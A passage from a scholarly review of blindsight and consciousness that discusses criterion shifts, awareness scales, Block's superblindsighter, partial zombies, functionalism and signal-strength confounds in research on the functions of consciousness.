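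Azzopardi and Cowey themselves later proposed an explanation that needs only one signal. The calculation of d′ assumes that the observer's criterion stays fixed. If it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, the yes/no test gives d′/√(1 + s²) instead of d′. With a true sensitivity of 1 and an s of 1, the measured value is about 0.71. Forced choice avoids this problem because the observer only compares two amounts of evidence. GY's answers also depended on his previous answers, as expected if his criterion was unstable.

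Phillips adopts this explanation and suggests that GY's criterion is unsteady because people steady their criteria by drawing on past experience of similar decisions, and GY makes almost no use of his blind field in daily life. Phillips also cites evidence that the √2 rule sometimes fails in healthy people. Michel and Lau object that GY's criterion was steady for movement in the same field. He may rely on movement there in daily life, but nobody has shown that he does. Michel and Lau suggest that he is conscious of the movement and can use that experience to keep his criterion steady, but has no such experience of still patterns.

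Michel and Lau think a shifting criterion does not explain the finding away, because a criterion can be perceptual. The cells in your brain that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, but you do not have a faint experience of an elephant each time. They think sensory activity must pass some level before it produces any experience, and that this level is separate from the criterion for saying yes. In blindsight the level may be so high that useful signals stay below it. They cite an experiment in which altering activity in the V1 of mice made the mice more or less ready to respond, with little change in sensitivity. The changes came too unpredictably for the mice to have adjusted their strategy. The experiment shows that a shift in the measured criterion can begin in the visual system, though it cannot show that the mice's experience changed.

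Phillips had anticipated this proposal. He calls it a rival worth developing but less economical, because it needs two kinds of criterion. He grants that independent evidence for a perceptual criterion would answer this objection. His stronger objection is that asking GY whether he is "aware" instead of whether he "sees" greatly changed his answers but is unlikely to change what his visual system does. Michel and Lau agree that instructions mainly affect the response. They therefore have to say that GY was reporting something other than an experience of the stimulus, and they suggest that he had learned to notice side effects such as his own eye movements.

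They also ask what Phillips would accept as evidence of unconscious vision. If every shift in criterion reflects only how people respond, two conditions with equal sensitivity could never differ in awareness. Peters, Ro and Lau had already warned in *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016) that researchers who insist on avoiding criterion effects may mislead themselves.

### Scales with more than two answers

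Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by giving patients more possible answers. The most common tool is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four levels, roughly "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear" and "clear". Overgaard and colleagues used it in 2008 with GR, a woman with damage to the left visual cortex. Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, reproduce her results for the part of the visual field affected by the damage.

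| Scale | GR's answer | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Seen | 7 | 6 |
| Two levels | Not seen | 26 | 12 |
| Four levels | Clear | 7 | 7 |
| Four levels | Almost clear | 11 | 8 |
| Four levels | Weak glimpse | 12 | 3 |
| Four levels | Not seen | 3 | 0 |

The patient was right on 18 of 33 trials whether she rated her experience on a scale with two answers or one with four. But she denied seeing anything on 26 trials with the two-answer scale and on only 3 with the four-answer scale, as we would expect if her criterion for reporting that she saw something had changed. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that her remaining vision was conscious. But three trials are far too few to show that her accuracy disappeared when she experienced nothing, and part of her visual cortex may have survived.

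In 2016, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi reported a similar change in SL, a better-mapped patient. When SL had only a two-level scale, her "guesses" included weak experiences that she could report separately on a four-level scale. When she reported no experience at all, she did no better than chance. Michel and Lau point out that SL was at chance on four of the five tasks and still reported some awareness more than half of the time, so whatever she was aware of was not helping her with those tasks.

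In *Dissociation between objective and subjective perceptual experiences* (2019), Clémentine Garric and colleagues describe a scale they designed to include awareness that is not visual. They put "I felt something" between "I don't think that I saw anything, but I am not sure" and "I saw something". They showed an X, an O or nothing to eight people who were completely blind in half of the visual field. Only one met their criteria for blindsight. Four others had what the team named "blindsense", meaning that they rated letters differently from blanks but could not tell which letter it was.

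Phillips (2020), in *Making sense of blindsense*, argues that this is neither new nor surprising, since anyone can be sure there is a letter on a distant sign without being able to read it. He also doubts that the one blindsight patient lacked awareness, because she chose "not sure" or "felt something" on more than half of the trials with a letter. Two of the blindsense patients had seemed unable to detect letters in the yes/no test, where they had one hit between them and no false alarms. The formula for d′ gives no usable value for such scores, because z(0) is minus infinity. Phillips thinks both patients were extremely conservative about saying yes, and that the longer scale revealed a sensitivity they already had.

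In their reply, Garric, Caetta and colleagues (2020) agree that yes/no questions make patients answer conservatively and hide some of their experience. They still think levels such as "I felt something" fit patients' experience better than purely visual ones.

### Aware of what?

The blindsense patients knew that something was there but had no idea which letter it was. Michel thinks researchers often neglect this distinction between being conscious of *something* and being conscious of the feature being judged. He calls inferring the second from evidence of the first the "criterion content fallacy". For example, someone might consciously see a grey blob but represent the tilt of its stripes only unconsciously. They would report a glimpse because they saw the blob, and the unconscious representation would let them guess the tilt.

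Experimenters commonly explain the second level of the Perceptual Awareness Scale as a feeling that something appeared, "not characterized by any content". A patient who chooses this level has not claimed to experience a letter's shape or a line's orientation. Researchers who count all such trials as conscious may therefore miss unconscious perception. As Michel notes, exposing this fallacy does not show that unconscious perception occurs.

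The distinction matters less if the vague experience guides the answer, as it seems to have done when GY judged colour. Alexander and Cowey found that he could say with almost perfect accuracy whether a patch was red or green. He explained that red gave him a stronger feeling than green. He could no longer do this when the researchers uncovered the patch slowly or had him open his eyes after it had appeared. He was apparently using the strength of a conscious feeling produced by the sudden change.

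Brogaard and Gatzia count this as unconscious perception of colour. They compare it to picking out Swedish fans at a football match by their blue and yellow face paint. You do not see the fans' nationality, and if you learned that half of them had swapped colours with the Danes, the paint would no longer make them seem Swedish. A real visual appearance does not depend on belief in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them.

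Brogaard and Gatzia are probably right that GY did not experience red, and Phillips accepts that GY's brain processes wavelength without giving him colour vision. But if a conscious feeling guided GY's choice, his success is poor evidence that people can make such choices without any relevant experience. Brogaard and Gatzia also argue that bias cannot explain the results, because forced-choice tests are free of response bias. This misses Phillips's point, because he thinks the bias is in the patient's denials of seeing, and he relies on forced choice to show how much the patient can really see.

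People also disagree about whether the awareness in type 2 blindsight is visual at all. Overgaard's review, *Visual experience and blindsight*, calls the literature's remarks about patients' remaining experience "often contradictory". GY at first said that he saw a shadow when something moved, but later he described a feeling that something had happened and said that the shadow had been a metaphor. Brogaard and Gatzia accept his later description. Phillips, citing Macpherson and Robert Foley in support, notes that GY often uses visual words such as "flash".

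An experiment by Stoerig and Barth gives some support to each side. They adjusted a moving, low-contrast texture in GY's sighted field until he agreed that it matched what a moving bar was like in his blind field. It is hard to see how he could have matched them if his experience in the blind field was not even slightly visual. They found no match for still patterns, because whenever GY could see anything in the sighted field, he called it simply "visual" and said it did not match. In his blind field, GY may have faintly visual awareness of movement but only non-visual awareness, or none, of still patterns. Azzopardi and Cowey found the same division by a different method.

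### Eye movements and pupils

A measure that did not depend on the patient's judgement would help. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) recorded pupil size, blinks and microsaccades (the tiny jumps the eyes make during a steady gaze) in eight patients who had lost part of their sight through brain damage. Four reported seeing or sensing something in the blind field on more than 10% of trials, and the team classed them as aware. The other four reported this less often.

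One patient, P4, a 63-year-old man, had responded to none of the targets in his blind field. His eyes did respond, so the researchers interviewed him. He said he sometimes felt movement or vibration there but thought this happened at random. They ran the test again and told him to press a key for any such sensation, whether or not he thought it was related to the targets. He now responded to 54% of the targets and never when there was no target. He also guessed their orientation correctly on 34 of 54 trials, which is modestly but significantly above chance.

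P4 had not mentioned his sensations earlier because he did not know that they had anything to do with vision, which is not quite the caution that Phillips describes. Even so, an experimenter who had stopped after the first test would have recorded no awareness at all. Michel's question still applies, since a feeling of vibration need not include the orientation of a target, and P4 said that he had guessed the orientation by instinct.

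Eye responses agreed with both behaviour and verbal reports in six of the eight patients. P5, a 72-year-old woman, was an exception. Her blinks and microsaccades changed when stimuli appeared in her blind field, but she rarely reported any awareness. Kronemer and colleagues suggest unconscious processing but say they cannot rule out unreported experience, so the eye measure does not settle whether her processing was unconscious. The measure was also weak, since a computer could not use the eye data to tell stimuli in the blind field from blanks reliably better than chance in either group. The researchers did not make the unaware patients guess, so nobody knows whether those patients had blindsight.

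### What depends on the answer

Many philosophical arguments begin with the premise that a person with blindsight sees something without experiencing it. If Phillips is right, the premise is false, because the injury has left the patient with a little conscious vision. The conclusions of those arguments might still be true, but they would need other support, as would the conclusions of some arguments in the science of consciousness. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses one such argument from Michel and Lau, who cite blindsight as evidence that consciousness and signal strength can vary independently.

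If Michel and Lau are right, a narrower version of the premise still holds: on some trials with faint, still stimuli, GY lacks experience of the feature he is judging. Even then he may be aware that something happened, so an argument that needs a complete absence of experience would have to use only the trials on which he has no such awareness. Azzopardi and Cowey's result counts as evidence of missing experience only because GY was worse at saying whether a pattern was there than his forced-choice scores predicted, even after they allowed for his caution. Anyone who uses the result to show that the experience is missing therefore cannot also claim that his ability to detect the pattern is intact.

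Finally, suppose that type 2 awareness is real but not visual. The patient then lacks visual experience, and one could still argue that people can do certain visual tasks without it. But this wouldn't show that they can do those tasks without any experience, because they may be using a feeling to choose their answers, as GY did to tell which patch was red.

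## Are people with blindsight partial zombies?

Suppose that at least some correct guesses in blindsight involve no visual experience. Phillips would not grant this, but many philosophers do, and it seems to lead quickly to a conclusion about zombies:

1. Visual function survives in the patient's blind field.
2. Visual experience does not.
3. So the patient is a partial zombie, with the functions of sight but not the experience in one part of the visual field.
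4. If one kind of experience can be missing while its functions remain, so can any other kind, and perhaps all of them at once.
5. So function does not fix experience.

The argument fails at step 3. Premise 1 is true only if it means that *some* visual functions survive. DB, for example, could tell an X from an O, but only when someone pressed him to guess. Step 3 requires a patient who keeps all the functions of sight, or at least all those a functionalist thinks make up visual experience, and nobody with blindsight does.

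Having some visual function without experience is too low a standard for calling someone a partial zombie. *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* notes that the pupils of people blinded by damage to the cortex still respond to light. Nobody thinks this makes them zombies of any kind. The editor of the journal that published Block's 1995 paper made a similar point in an added note, writing that if the blindsight patient is a partial zombie, then trivially so are all of us.

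Step 4 is also doubtful, but the argument does not need it. Even one person who had all the functions of sight but no visual experience would show that function does not fix visual experience.

A more careful argument would start with a real patient and imagine restoring the functions he lacks, one at a time, without restoring visual experience. If nothing prevents this, we eventually reach someone who can do everything a sighted person can but has no visual experience. Block imagined an early stage of this process.

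### Superblindsight

A real patient usually guesses only when an experimenter offers him a few options. Block asks us to suppose that someone could train him to prompt himself whenever he liked. Information from the blind field would then pop into his thoughts, as the solution to a problem sometimes does. He might remark, without being asked, that he knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field although he doesn't see it. He could also contrast seeing an X on one side of his visual field with merely knowing that there is one on the other.

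If he is right about himself, the content that there is an X is access conscious, because he can use it in reasoning, action and speech, but he has no visual experience of the X. He may well experience the *thought* that there is an X, but Block's claim is about the state of the visual system that gives rise to the thought.

Block uses the superblindsighter, whom he calls "a very limited partial zombie", to argue that access consciousness and experience are different concepts, so there is no contradiction in having the first without the second. A robot that computed everything a person computes but felt nothing would make the same point, but many philosophers deny that such a robot is possible even in principle, and Block wanted a less controversial example.

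He does not claim that superblindsight exists. Training has produced several effects in patients that look a bit like it, but each case he investigated turned out to be something else. He finds this striking because it suggests that access and experience are closely connected in fact, even if they are different concepts.

Whether real patients already have access without experience depends partly on how we define access. In a commentary published with Block's paper, the philosopher George Graham discussed a man who could not recognise his colleagues' faces but whose skin responded when he heard the right name. Graham argued that access, like any other mental ability, can be damaged without being destroyed, so perhaps the man had a little access to whose face it was. Block replied that ordinary blindsight would count as access without experience on such a weak definition, but that this would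 only be a change in wording, because the patients would be able to do no more than before.

The philosopher Michael Tye connected blindsight with the zombie debate in *Blindsight, the Absent Qualia Hypothesis, and the Mystery of Consciousness* (1993). According to Block, Tye argues that the brain's systems for recognising objects and for directing attention in space play no part in blindsight, so the processing is very different from that of normal sight. Block answers that superblindsight does not require those systems, because whatever lets a real patient tell an X from an O is enough.

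This is a fair defence of the thought experiment, but it limits how the experiment can be used. A superblindsighter built this way still lacks many of the functions of a normal visual system, so he does not have a sighted person's functional organisation, even if he can reason and talk about the X.

### Farah and the hydraulic computer

Martha Farah, a psychologist who also commented on Block's paper, proposed that there are no superblindsighters because awareness depends on the quality of the information in the perceptual system itself. She observed that in every known case, perception without awareness is worse than normal perception. If the brain had a separate system for consciousness, we would expect an injury to occasionally destroy it and leave perception as good as before.

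Much of the evidence on blindsight fits functionalism. In Morland and colleagues' study, the patients who could judge moving stimuli were the same ones who reported awareness. Patients are generally poor at perceiving both form and motion, and their awareness of both is also poor. A functionalist would expect awareness to match ability in this way, so it is hard to see how these findings could be evidence that experience is something over and above function.

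Block answers Farah with the example of a hydraulic computer, which works by moving water. It would not work normally without the water. An electrical computer could have the same organisation and work well without any water, but that would not show that the water in the hydraulic computer does nothing. Experience might play a similar role in people. An injury that removed experience would then make a person's perception worse, even if some other kind of system could do the same work without it.

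Farah grants that consciousness might depend in this way on how a system is built. But the two computers have the same organisation, so a single diagram of what their parts do would describe both, and it would not contain a box for water. She concludes that if experience is like the water, we should not expect to find a separate component of the mind whose function is consciousness.

Block's analogy defends the possibility of zombies against Farah's observation, but it does not support the argument from blindsight. A person with blindsight is like a hydraulic computer that has lost some of its water, whereas a zombie would be like the electrical computer. The hydraulic computer's breakdown does not show whether the electrical one is possible.

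Block also disputes that perception without awareness is always poor in information. Under some conditions DB could make out finer detail in parts of his blind field than in his sighted field. Some people who cannot recognise faces respond faster to Prince Charles's name after seeing Lady Diana's face, although they insist they do not know whose face it is. Experience can also contain very little information. With your eyes closed you can still experience the difference between light and dark, but this experience probably contains less information than a blindsight patient needs to shape his hand to an object.

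These examples are a problem for the view that experience is just rich information. They are less of a problem for functionalism in general, because none of the patients can *use* the information as a sighted person would. Block thinks Farah's word "degraded" makes more sense as a description of poor access.

### Would a superblindsighter see?

Daniel Dennett thinks a superblindsighter would see, though not very well. He had argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that a patient who learned to prompt himself would regain consciousness of events in the blind field. His remaining blindness would be his inability to tell much about them. Dennett thinks that mental states differ in how rich their content is and how much influence they have, and that there is no further ingredient for the patient to lack.

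In his commentary on Block, he complains that the thought experiment leaves the two sides of the visual field unequal. The superblindsighter can tell that there is an X in the blind field, but in the sighted field he can also tell its size, colour and typeface and what is behind it. This alone might be why he says that he sees one and merely knows about the other. A fair test would have to make the content equal, and there are two ways to do it:

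- **Enrich the blind side.** The patient now knows, swiftly and without effort, that there is a bright orange italic X about two inches high, on a blue-green background, with a pale grey smudge on one arm. Dennett would not believe him if he denied having any visual experience.
- **Impoverish the sighted side.** All the patient can now tell about either X is that it is not an O. Dennett thinks most people would be baffled by his claim that he experiences one of them and not the other.

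Block concedes that the enriched patient is hard to believe in. He suspects that we imagine the patient having something like a picture of the X, and that we find it very natural to assume that people experience such pictures. He even finds it somewhat plausible that, in human beings, information this rich is always enough for experience. Kauffmann (2004) argues in *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* that Block should not accept this idea. Block's own reply contains some evidence against the idea. The psychologists Cooper and Shepard found that people who had practised rotating mental images until it became automatic no longer reported any images, though the data still suggested that they were rotating them.

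Block has a better answer to the impoverished case. Telling light from dark with closed eyes is an experience with hardly any content, so poor content cannot explain why the superblindsighter's knowledge is unlike sight. Dennett could reply that the two states also differ in their influence, since the superblindsighter has to prompt himself. But if they differ in that way, the example no longer tests whether there is a further ingredient.

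Dennett is right that an unequal comparison cannot reveal a further ingredient, but his examples do not show that there is none. They rely on our reluctance to believe a kind of patient nobody has ever met, and we may be reluctant only because rich visual information comes with experience in everyone we have met.

Dennett also objects to Block's evidence. Block relies on what the patient says, and what people say is the best test of access. Dennett infers that the idea of experience independent of access is incoherent. This goes too far, since we often measure one thing by means of another. But the objection does raise a problem for the case of the superblindsighter, because he can use the information freely and the only evidence that he doesn't experience it is his own opinion.

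Other critics deny that the superblindsighter has the relevant kind of access. The philosopher Bernard Kobes points out that the visual state seems only to cause a thought, and that the patient reasons from the thought. By Block's own definition, a state is not access conscious if its content becomes available only through another state. Block agrees that the visual state would not be access conscious if it could have an effect only by causing one specific thought, but he sees no reason to imagine the case that way. In genuine superblindsight, he says, the content of the visual state would itself be freely available.

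This reply creates a difficulty. Information that pops into someone's thoughts sounds much like the arrangement Kobes describes. If the patient can instead use the visual state directly, for whatever purpose he likes, he is much more like someone who sees, and Dennett's suggestion that he does see becomes harder to resist.

Kauffmann also denies that superblindsight is access without experience, and says the same of inverse Anton's syndrome, in which people deny seeing things that they apparently can see. He would exclude "weak dispositional states" from access consciousness, and suggests that it is better understood as a person's reflective consciousness of an experience. If we define access that way, nobody can have it without experience, because there has to be an experience to reflect on. But the definition doesn't settle whether someone could do everything Block's patient does without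 any visual experience, only whether we would call that access.

### Blindsight as a lawful case

People who think zombies are conceivable need not see blindsight as a step towards being a zombie. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance compares two systems with the same organisation. His coherence principle, which applies within a single mind, says that people experience the information that is directly available for global control, meaning that they can use it immediately to guide a wide range of behaviour, including speech. Braddock, in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, takes the phrase "direct availability for global control" from Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

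A sighted person who sees a vertical line can describe it, point to it, remember it or use it to solve a puzzle. In someone with blindsight, information about the same line can influence a forced guess but is not available for all those other uses. The coherence principle therefore predicts that the sighted person will experience the line and the patient will not. Blindsight is an ordinary case of availability and experience going together, not an exception to the principle.

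Chalmers regards this principle, like organisational invariance, as a law of nature, so he can accept it and still find zombies conceivable. Blindsight gives no reason to think the law fails in our world.

Superblindsight would be a harder case. In *Availability*, a 1997 response to Block, Chalmers suggests that the principle may need refining. Perhaps experience, or at least intense experience, requires high-bandwidth availability, in which a lot of information gets through. Block's patient, who has to prompt himself to learn that there is an X, might then not be a counterexample. Chalmers says that counterexamples would help make the definition more exact.

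Redefining availability is reasonable when a theory is new, but if researchers do this whenever someone has availability without experience, the two will always match and the principle will be impossible to refute. A refinement would be worth more if it predicted something new. For example, if experience depends on bandwidth, a patient who gradually learned to get more information from his blind field should at some point begin to say that he sees.

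### The nearest real candidates

A few people and animals with blindsight do act on information from the blind field without being prompted. These "spontaneous actors" seem more like Block's imaginary patient than DB does.

TN avoided obstacles without knowing he was doing so, so information about them seems to have guided his walking but not his thoughts. A superblindsighter would know that the obstacles were there and could tell us about them.

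GY is closer in this respect, since he sometimes knows that something has moved without seeing it, but he often knows very little else about it. Block notes that he also seems to have some kind of conscious sensation at such times. In 2008 Persaud and Lau gave GY several philosophers' definitions of qualia and asked when he had qualia. He said he had none in his blind field in everyday life, and had them only very rarely in experiments where he did well, on very easy trials with a very bright stimulus. He wasn't sure even about those trials. So GY denies having experiences on most of the trials he gets right, but he never comes near the easy, general use of information that would make him a superblindsighter.

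The monkey Helen used her remaining vision more freely than either man. Block wondered whether she could simply see, since the surgeons had left some of her visual cortex. Humphrey replied that only a tiny piece was left. At best it would have given her a small patch of vision in the top right-hand corner of the right eye's field, yet she always looked straight at objects. He accepted that her blindsight was "super" in that she used it without prompting. But she could not tell a circle from a triangle, so in that respect she did worse than some human patients.

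It is also unclear what Helen experienced. After she had learned to reach for a light, she would also try to reach for a sound. Block took Humphrey to mean that lights might be giving her something like experiences of sound. Humphrey says he meant the opposite. He thinks she noticed the light without any sensation, and so had no way to tell it from a noise. Her behaviour fits both interpretations, and she could not report what she experienced.

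In *The achromatic 'philosophical zombie', a syndrome of cerebral achromatopsia with color anopsognosia*, Carota and Calabrese (2013) describe a man who is a candidate for a partial zombie. Strokes on both sides of his brain had left him with cerebral achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision caused by damage to the brain rather than the eyes. He was 48, according to Discover, and said that his vision was entirely colourless but otherwise normal. Yet when shown hundreds of circles in 12 basic colours, he named most of the colours correctly, whereas random guesses would be right about one time in twelve.

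The man in the 2013 report could name the colours, which is much more impressive than choosing between two options. This also differs from the better-known pattern in cerebral achromatopsia. *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* explains that some patients with the condition can neither see nor tell apart the colours of a figure and its background, but easily see the figure even when it differs from the background only in colour. Their brains use differences in colour to find shapes, but the patients cannot name the colours.

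Carota and Calabrese call his condition "color anopsognosia", meaning that he did not know he was seeing colours, and compare him to a philosophical zombie. Discover objects that he does not always behave as though he can see colours, because he says he can't. A real colour zombie would talk about the red of a tomato like anyone else.

The man also rated his confidence as a percentage, and it rose with his accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that he was simply guessing. He therefore had some idea of which answers were correct, unlike GY when betting on his blind field. Perhaps the man had a faint experience of colour, or some other feeling that went with each colour, and did not think of it as seeing. Or he may have had good information about colour, and about how reliable that information was, with no experience of colour at all. The second possibility would make him something like a superblindsighter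 for colour, but the results do not favour it over the first. Carota and Calabrese say that the mechanisms remain poorly understood.

Kim and Chong (2026) argue in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* that researchers who ask about awareness too crudely may miss some of it. Function and experience will then seem to have separated, when the mismatch is between two measurements. Kim and Chong do not deny that function and experience can separate, but they think researchers have overestimated how far. In the colour case, the man's general statement that everything looks colourless is a much coarser measure than his hundreds of answers about individual circles. It would help to know how he would have described his experience of each circle.

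### Which kind of functionalism is at risk?

Suppose a real superblindsighter convinced everyone that he had no visual experience in his blind field. His case would refute the theory that visual experience is just the availability of visual information for reasoning, action and speech, if the theory requires only modest availability.

Most functionalists could accept the result. Block himself says that real patients have poor access to what is in the blind field, the superblindsighter has medium access, and most of us have high-quality access to what we see. A functionalist can identify experience with high-quality access and say that the superblindsighter's access falls short of it. Alternatively, functionalists can say that experience depends on the *kind* of processing and not the amount, which would allow that an animal that reasons very little may have experiences as vivid as ours. They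 would then look for a kind of processing that occurs in ordinary sight but not in the superblindsighter.

Block also mentions a "super-duper-blindsighter", whose blindsight works as well as his sight. The table also includes a case in which the match is complete.

| The person | What he does with blind-field information | What would be false if he had no visual experience there |
|---|---|---|
| Real blindsight patient | Guesses when someone gives him options | Theories on which simple discrimination is enough for experience |
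| Superblindsighter | Prompts himself, then knows and reports simple facts | Theories on which medium access is enough |
| Super-duper-blindsighter | Uses it as well as he uses sight, but says that he doesn't see | Theories on which using visual information well is enough, whatever the person believes about it |
| Complete functional match | Uses it as well as he uses sight, and says that he sees | Functionalism in general |

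The super-duper-blindsighter would be a serious challenge to functionalism, but even he is not a functional duplicate of a sighted person. He believes he sees on only one side of his visual field, and people's beliefs about their own states are part of their functional organisation. Some functionalists could therefore accept that he has no visual experience on the other side, because he doesn't believe he is seeing there. Others could insist that he does have visual experience there and is mistaken about it. The case would also be consistent with Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, which applies only when the functional organisation is the same.

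Cases further down the table would count more strongly against functionalism, but the evidence that experience is missing from them is weaker. A real patient fails at many visual tasks and says that he sees nothing. The super-duper-blindsighter fails at none of them, so the only evidence is his own report. The person in the last row would say that he saw perfectly well, and nobody would have any reason to think he was wrong.

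## Does blindsight show what experience is for?

Blindsight patients lose visual experience and the free use of visual information at the same time. Some have taken this to suggest that experience used to help them use the information. People who call the patients partial zombies draw almost the opposite lesson, stressing what the patients can still do.

The standard example is Marcel's thirsty patient, who would not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

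1. The patient's brain registers the glass well enough for him to guess correctly about it.
2. He has no experience of the glass.
3. He is thirsty, but he does not reach for it.
4. A sighted person would experience the glass and would reach for it.
5. So experience enables people to use information in reasoning, speech and deliberate action.

Block describes a similar argument about epilepsy. Wilder Penfield observed people who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, mechanically and supposedly without consciousness. The philosopher John Searle concluded that consciousness promotes flexible and creative behaviour, because flexibility and creativity disappeared along with it.

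Functionalists should welcome this conclusion, because it implies that removing an experience without replacing it would not leave a functional duplicate. But it also suits dualists who think experience is a non-physical property that affects the brain, and anyone who agrees with Block that experience might be like the water in a hydraulic computer. On those views, something else might do the same job without any experience. Studying patients can't show whether that is possible, because a brain injury doesn't supply a substitute.

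### Two losses with one name

Block calls the reasoning "substantially confused but also substantially right". The confusion comes from the word "consciousness", which can refer to experience of the glass or to access to the information that it is there. The patient lacks both. Lacking access obviously stops him from using the information rationally, because having access means being able to use it that way. Block thinks people mistakenly apply this obvious truth to experience, where it is not obvious at all. He compares them to seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters who used one term for both heat and temperature. When they compared two heat sources by melting paraffin, the first came out hotter, but when they used ice, the second did.

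The patient's behaviour fits at least three explanations:

- The injury removed the experience, and without experience he had no access.
- The injury removed the experience and the access separately.
- The injury removed the access, and without access he had no experience.

Only the first supports the claim that experience helps people use information. Block sees no fallacy in proposing this claim, only in assuming that the case of the thirsty patient has already shown it to be true.

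A model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter suggests how the first explanation might work. In this model, specialised brain systems process such things as faces, words and spatial layout. They send their results to a system for phenomenal consciousness, which passes them on to an executive system that controls reasoning and action. In blindsight, the injury has cut the link between the spatial system and the consciousness system, so the information that there is a vertical line never reaches the executive system. But the spatial system also connects directly to the systems that produce responses, and this can make a guess of "vertical" more likely.

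Block calls the model highly speculative, though some findings about reading fit it. Some people with brain damage can no longer read a word at a glance and have to work it out letter by letter. They can still guess at words they have had no time to read, and they guessed better after seeing a word for a quarter of a second than after two seconds. Perhaps the longer exposure gave the executive system time to start spelling the word out, which interfered with the direct connection. These findings don't show whether the system in the middle has anything to do with experience. The model would explain the same behaviour if Schacter had described that system only as one that makes information widely available.

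Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) do not accept Block's distinction, and propose that phenomenal and access consciousness are two necessary conditions for consciousness rather than two kinds of it. On their view, a patient without access to the glass is not conscious of it. The thirsty patient would then be even weaker evidence that consciousness makes information usable, because access would already be part of what "consciousness" means.

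### The problem of weak signals

Block's remark about Marcel's poetic licence points to another weakness in the argument. If the patient has too little information to tell that a glass is there, that alone explains why he doesn't reach for it, whatever he experiences. The same explanation would apply to a sighted person who didn't reach for a glass in thick fog.

The same problem affects experiments on healthy people. Signal strength is how well a given observer can discriminate a stimulus. A sudden loud noise has high signal strength, while a faint pattern shown for a tenth of a second has low signal strength. It differs from physical intensity, because paying attention to a stimulus can make it easier to discriminate without changing the stimulus. People are usually conscious of strong signals, and strong signals are also more useful, so when someone succeeds at a task, it is hard to tell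 whether consciousness or signal strength is responsible.

Michel argues in *Consciousness doesn't do that* (2026) that most research on the functions of consciousness has this flaw. Grilo (2026) published a machine-written summary of the paper under the same title, and Michel approved it. Researchers typically compare visible stimuli with stimuli made invisible, for example by dimming them or flashing another image straight afterwards. Michel thinks nearly all such methods work by weakening the signal, often until it is useless. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog, he imagines an experimenter who makes people close their eyes on some trials. Every visual function would then seem to require consciousness, but only because the experimenter compared conscious vision with no vision.

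Michel argues that a weak signal alone can explain why some functions survive when people are unaware of the stimulus and others do not, because harder tasks need stronger signals. He gives the analogy that he could lift 20 grams as well as an Olympic weightlifter, and the difference between them would show only with heavier weights.

He applies this to conditioning, in which an animal or a person learns that one stimulus predicts another. In trace conditioning, the two are separated by a gap, such as a pause between a tone and a puff of air to the eye. Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues (2011) report in *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients* that when people are distracted by another task, only those who can state the connection learn it. This seems to suggest that learning across a gap requires consciousness, but according to Grilo's summary, distracted people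 fail to learn even when experimenters have told them the connection, and trace conditioning can take place in sleep and under anaesthesia. Michel explains the distracted people's failure by proposing that distraction weakens the signal from the tone, and that learning across a gap is hard enough for this to matter.

Michel also discusses learning which actions bring a reward. Skora and colleagues found that people could not learn this way from stimuli hidden from awareness, and concluded that such learning requires consciousness. Yet monkeys with blindsight have learned to move their eyes to a hidden area by using cues that they apparently did not know had appeared. Headless cockroaches can learn something similar. Michel argues that the learning survives in blindsight because the signal can stay fairly strong without consciousness.

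These examples show that signal strength is a serious rival explanation, but not that consciousness has no function. Michel also thinks that armchair reasoning about this function is unreliable. Even if a conscious state plays some role, it may not play it *because* it is conscious. For example, people who report having no mental images do just as well at tasks such as remembering the tilt of a line, which many people think they do by picturing it. This is close to Block's complaint, since both warn against treating something that merely accompanies experience as its effect.

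### Equal performance, different awareness

A better experiment would compare two conditions in which people do equally well but differ in how often they are aware of the stimulus. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco call this performance matching in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, and describe a 2006 example by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham. Lau and Passingham briefly showed people a diamond or a square, followed after a varying delay by a masking figure. People said which shape it was and whether they had consciously seen it. At two of the delays they were about equally accurate, but reported seeing the shape more often at one than at the other. Brain scans linked this difference to activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, and not to the visual areas. Maniscalco and Lau later reproduced the behavioural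 result.

Researchers can't get the same benefit by discarding the wrong answers afterwards. Suppose people choose between two shapes and are right on 90% of the trials where they are aware of the shape and 60% of the trials where they aren't. If they guess at random whenever they don't perceive the shape, 10 of the 90 correct answers in every 100 aware trials are lucky guesses, compared with 40 of the 60 in every 100 unaware trials. Looking only at correct answers would make performance 100% in both conditions, but people would still have perceived the shape much less often in the unaware trials.

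Signal detection theory can explain how equally accurate people might differ in awareness. Morales and colleagues imagine an observer who has to classify stimuli as S1 or S2. In condition A, the evidence has a mean of −1 for S1 and +1 for S2, with a standard deviation of 1. In condition B, these values double to means of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The observer answers "S2" whenever the evidence is above 0, and feels confident whenever it is above 2 or below −2.

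The means are two standard deviations apart in both conditions, so d′ is 2 and the observer is right 84% of the time. But the observer is confident on about 16% of trials in condition A and 52% in condition B, because extreme values are more common in B. Accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to noise, while confidence also depends on the total amount of evidence. Koizumi and colleagues found this pattern with moving dots. When they added dots but kept the same proportion moving in one direction, people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

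Confidence and experience usually go together, but they are not the same thing. The example also shows that matching performance holds little else constant. Accuracy is the same in conditions A and B, but the observer's internal evidence is quite different.

### GY's bets and mistakes

Persaud and colleagues also used performance matching when they compared GY's two visual fields. He had to say whether a vertical grating was above or below a horizontal one. On some blocks of trials he also said whether he had seen the stimuli. On others he could bet money on his answer or take a 50:50 coin flip instead. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, give the results:

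| | Sighted field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
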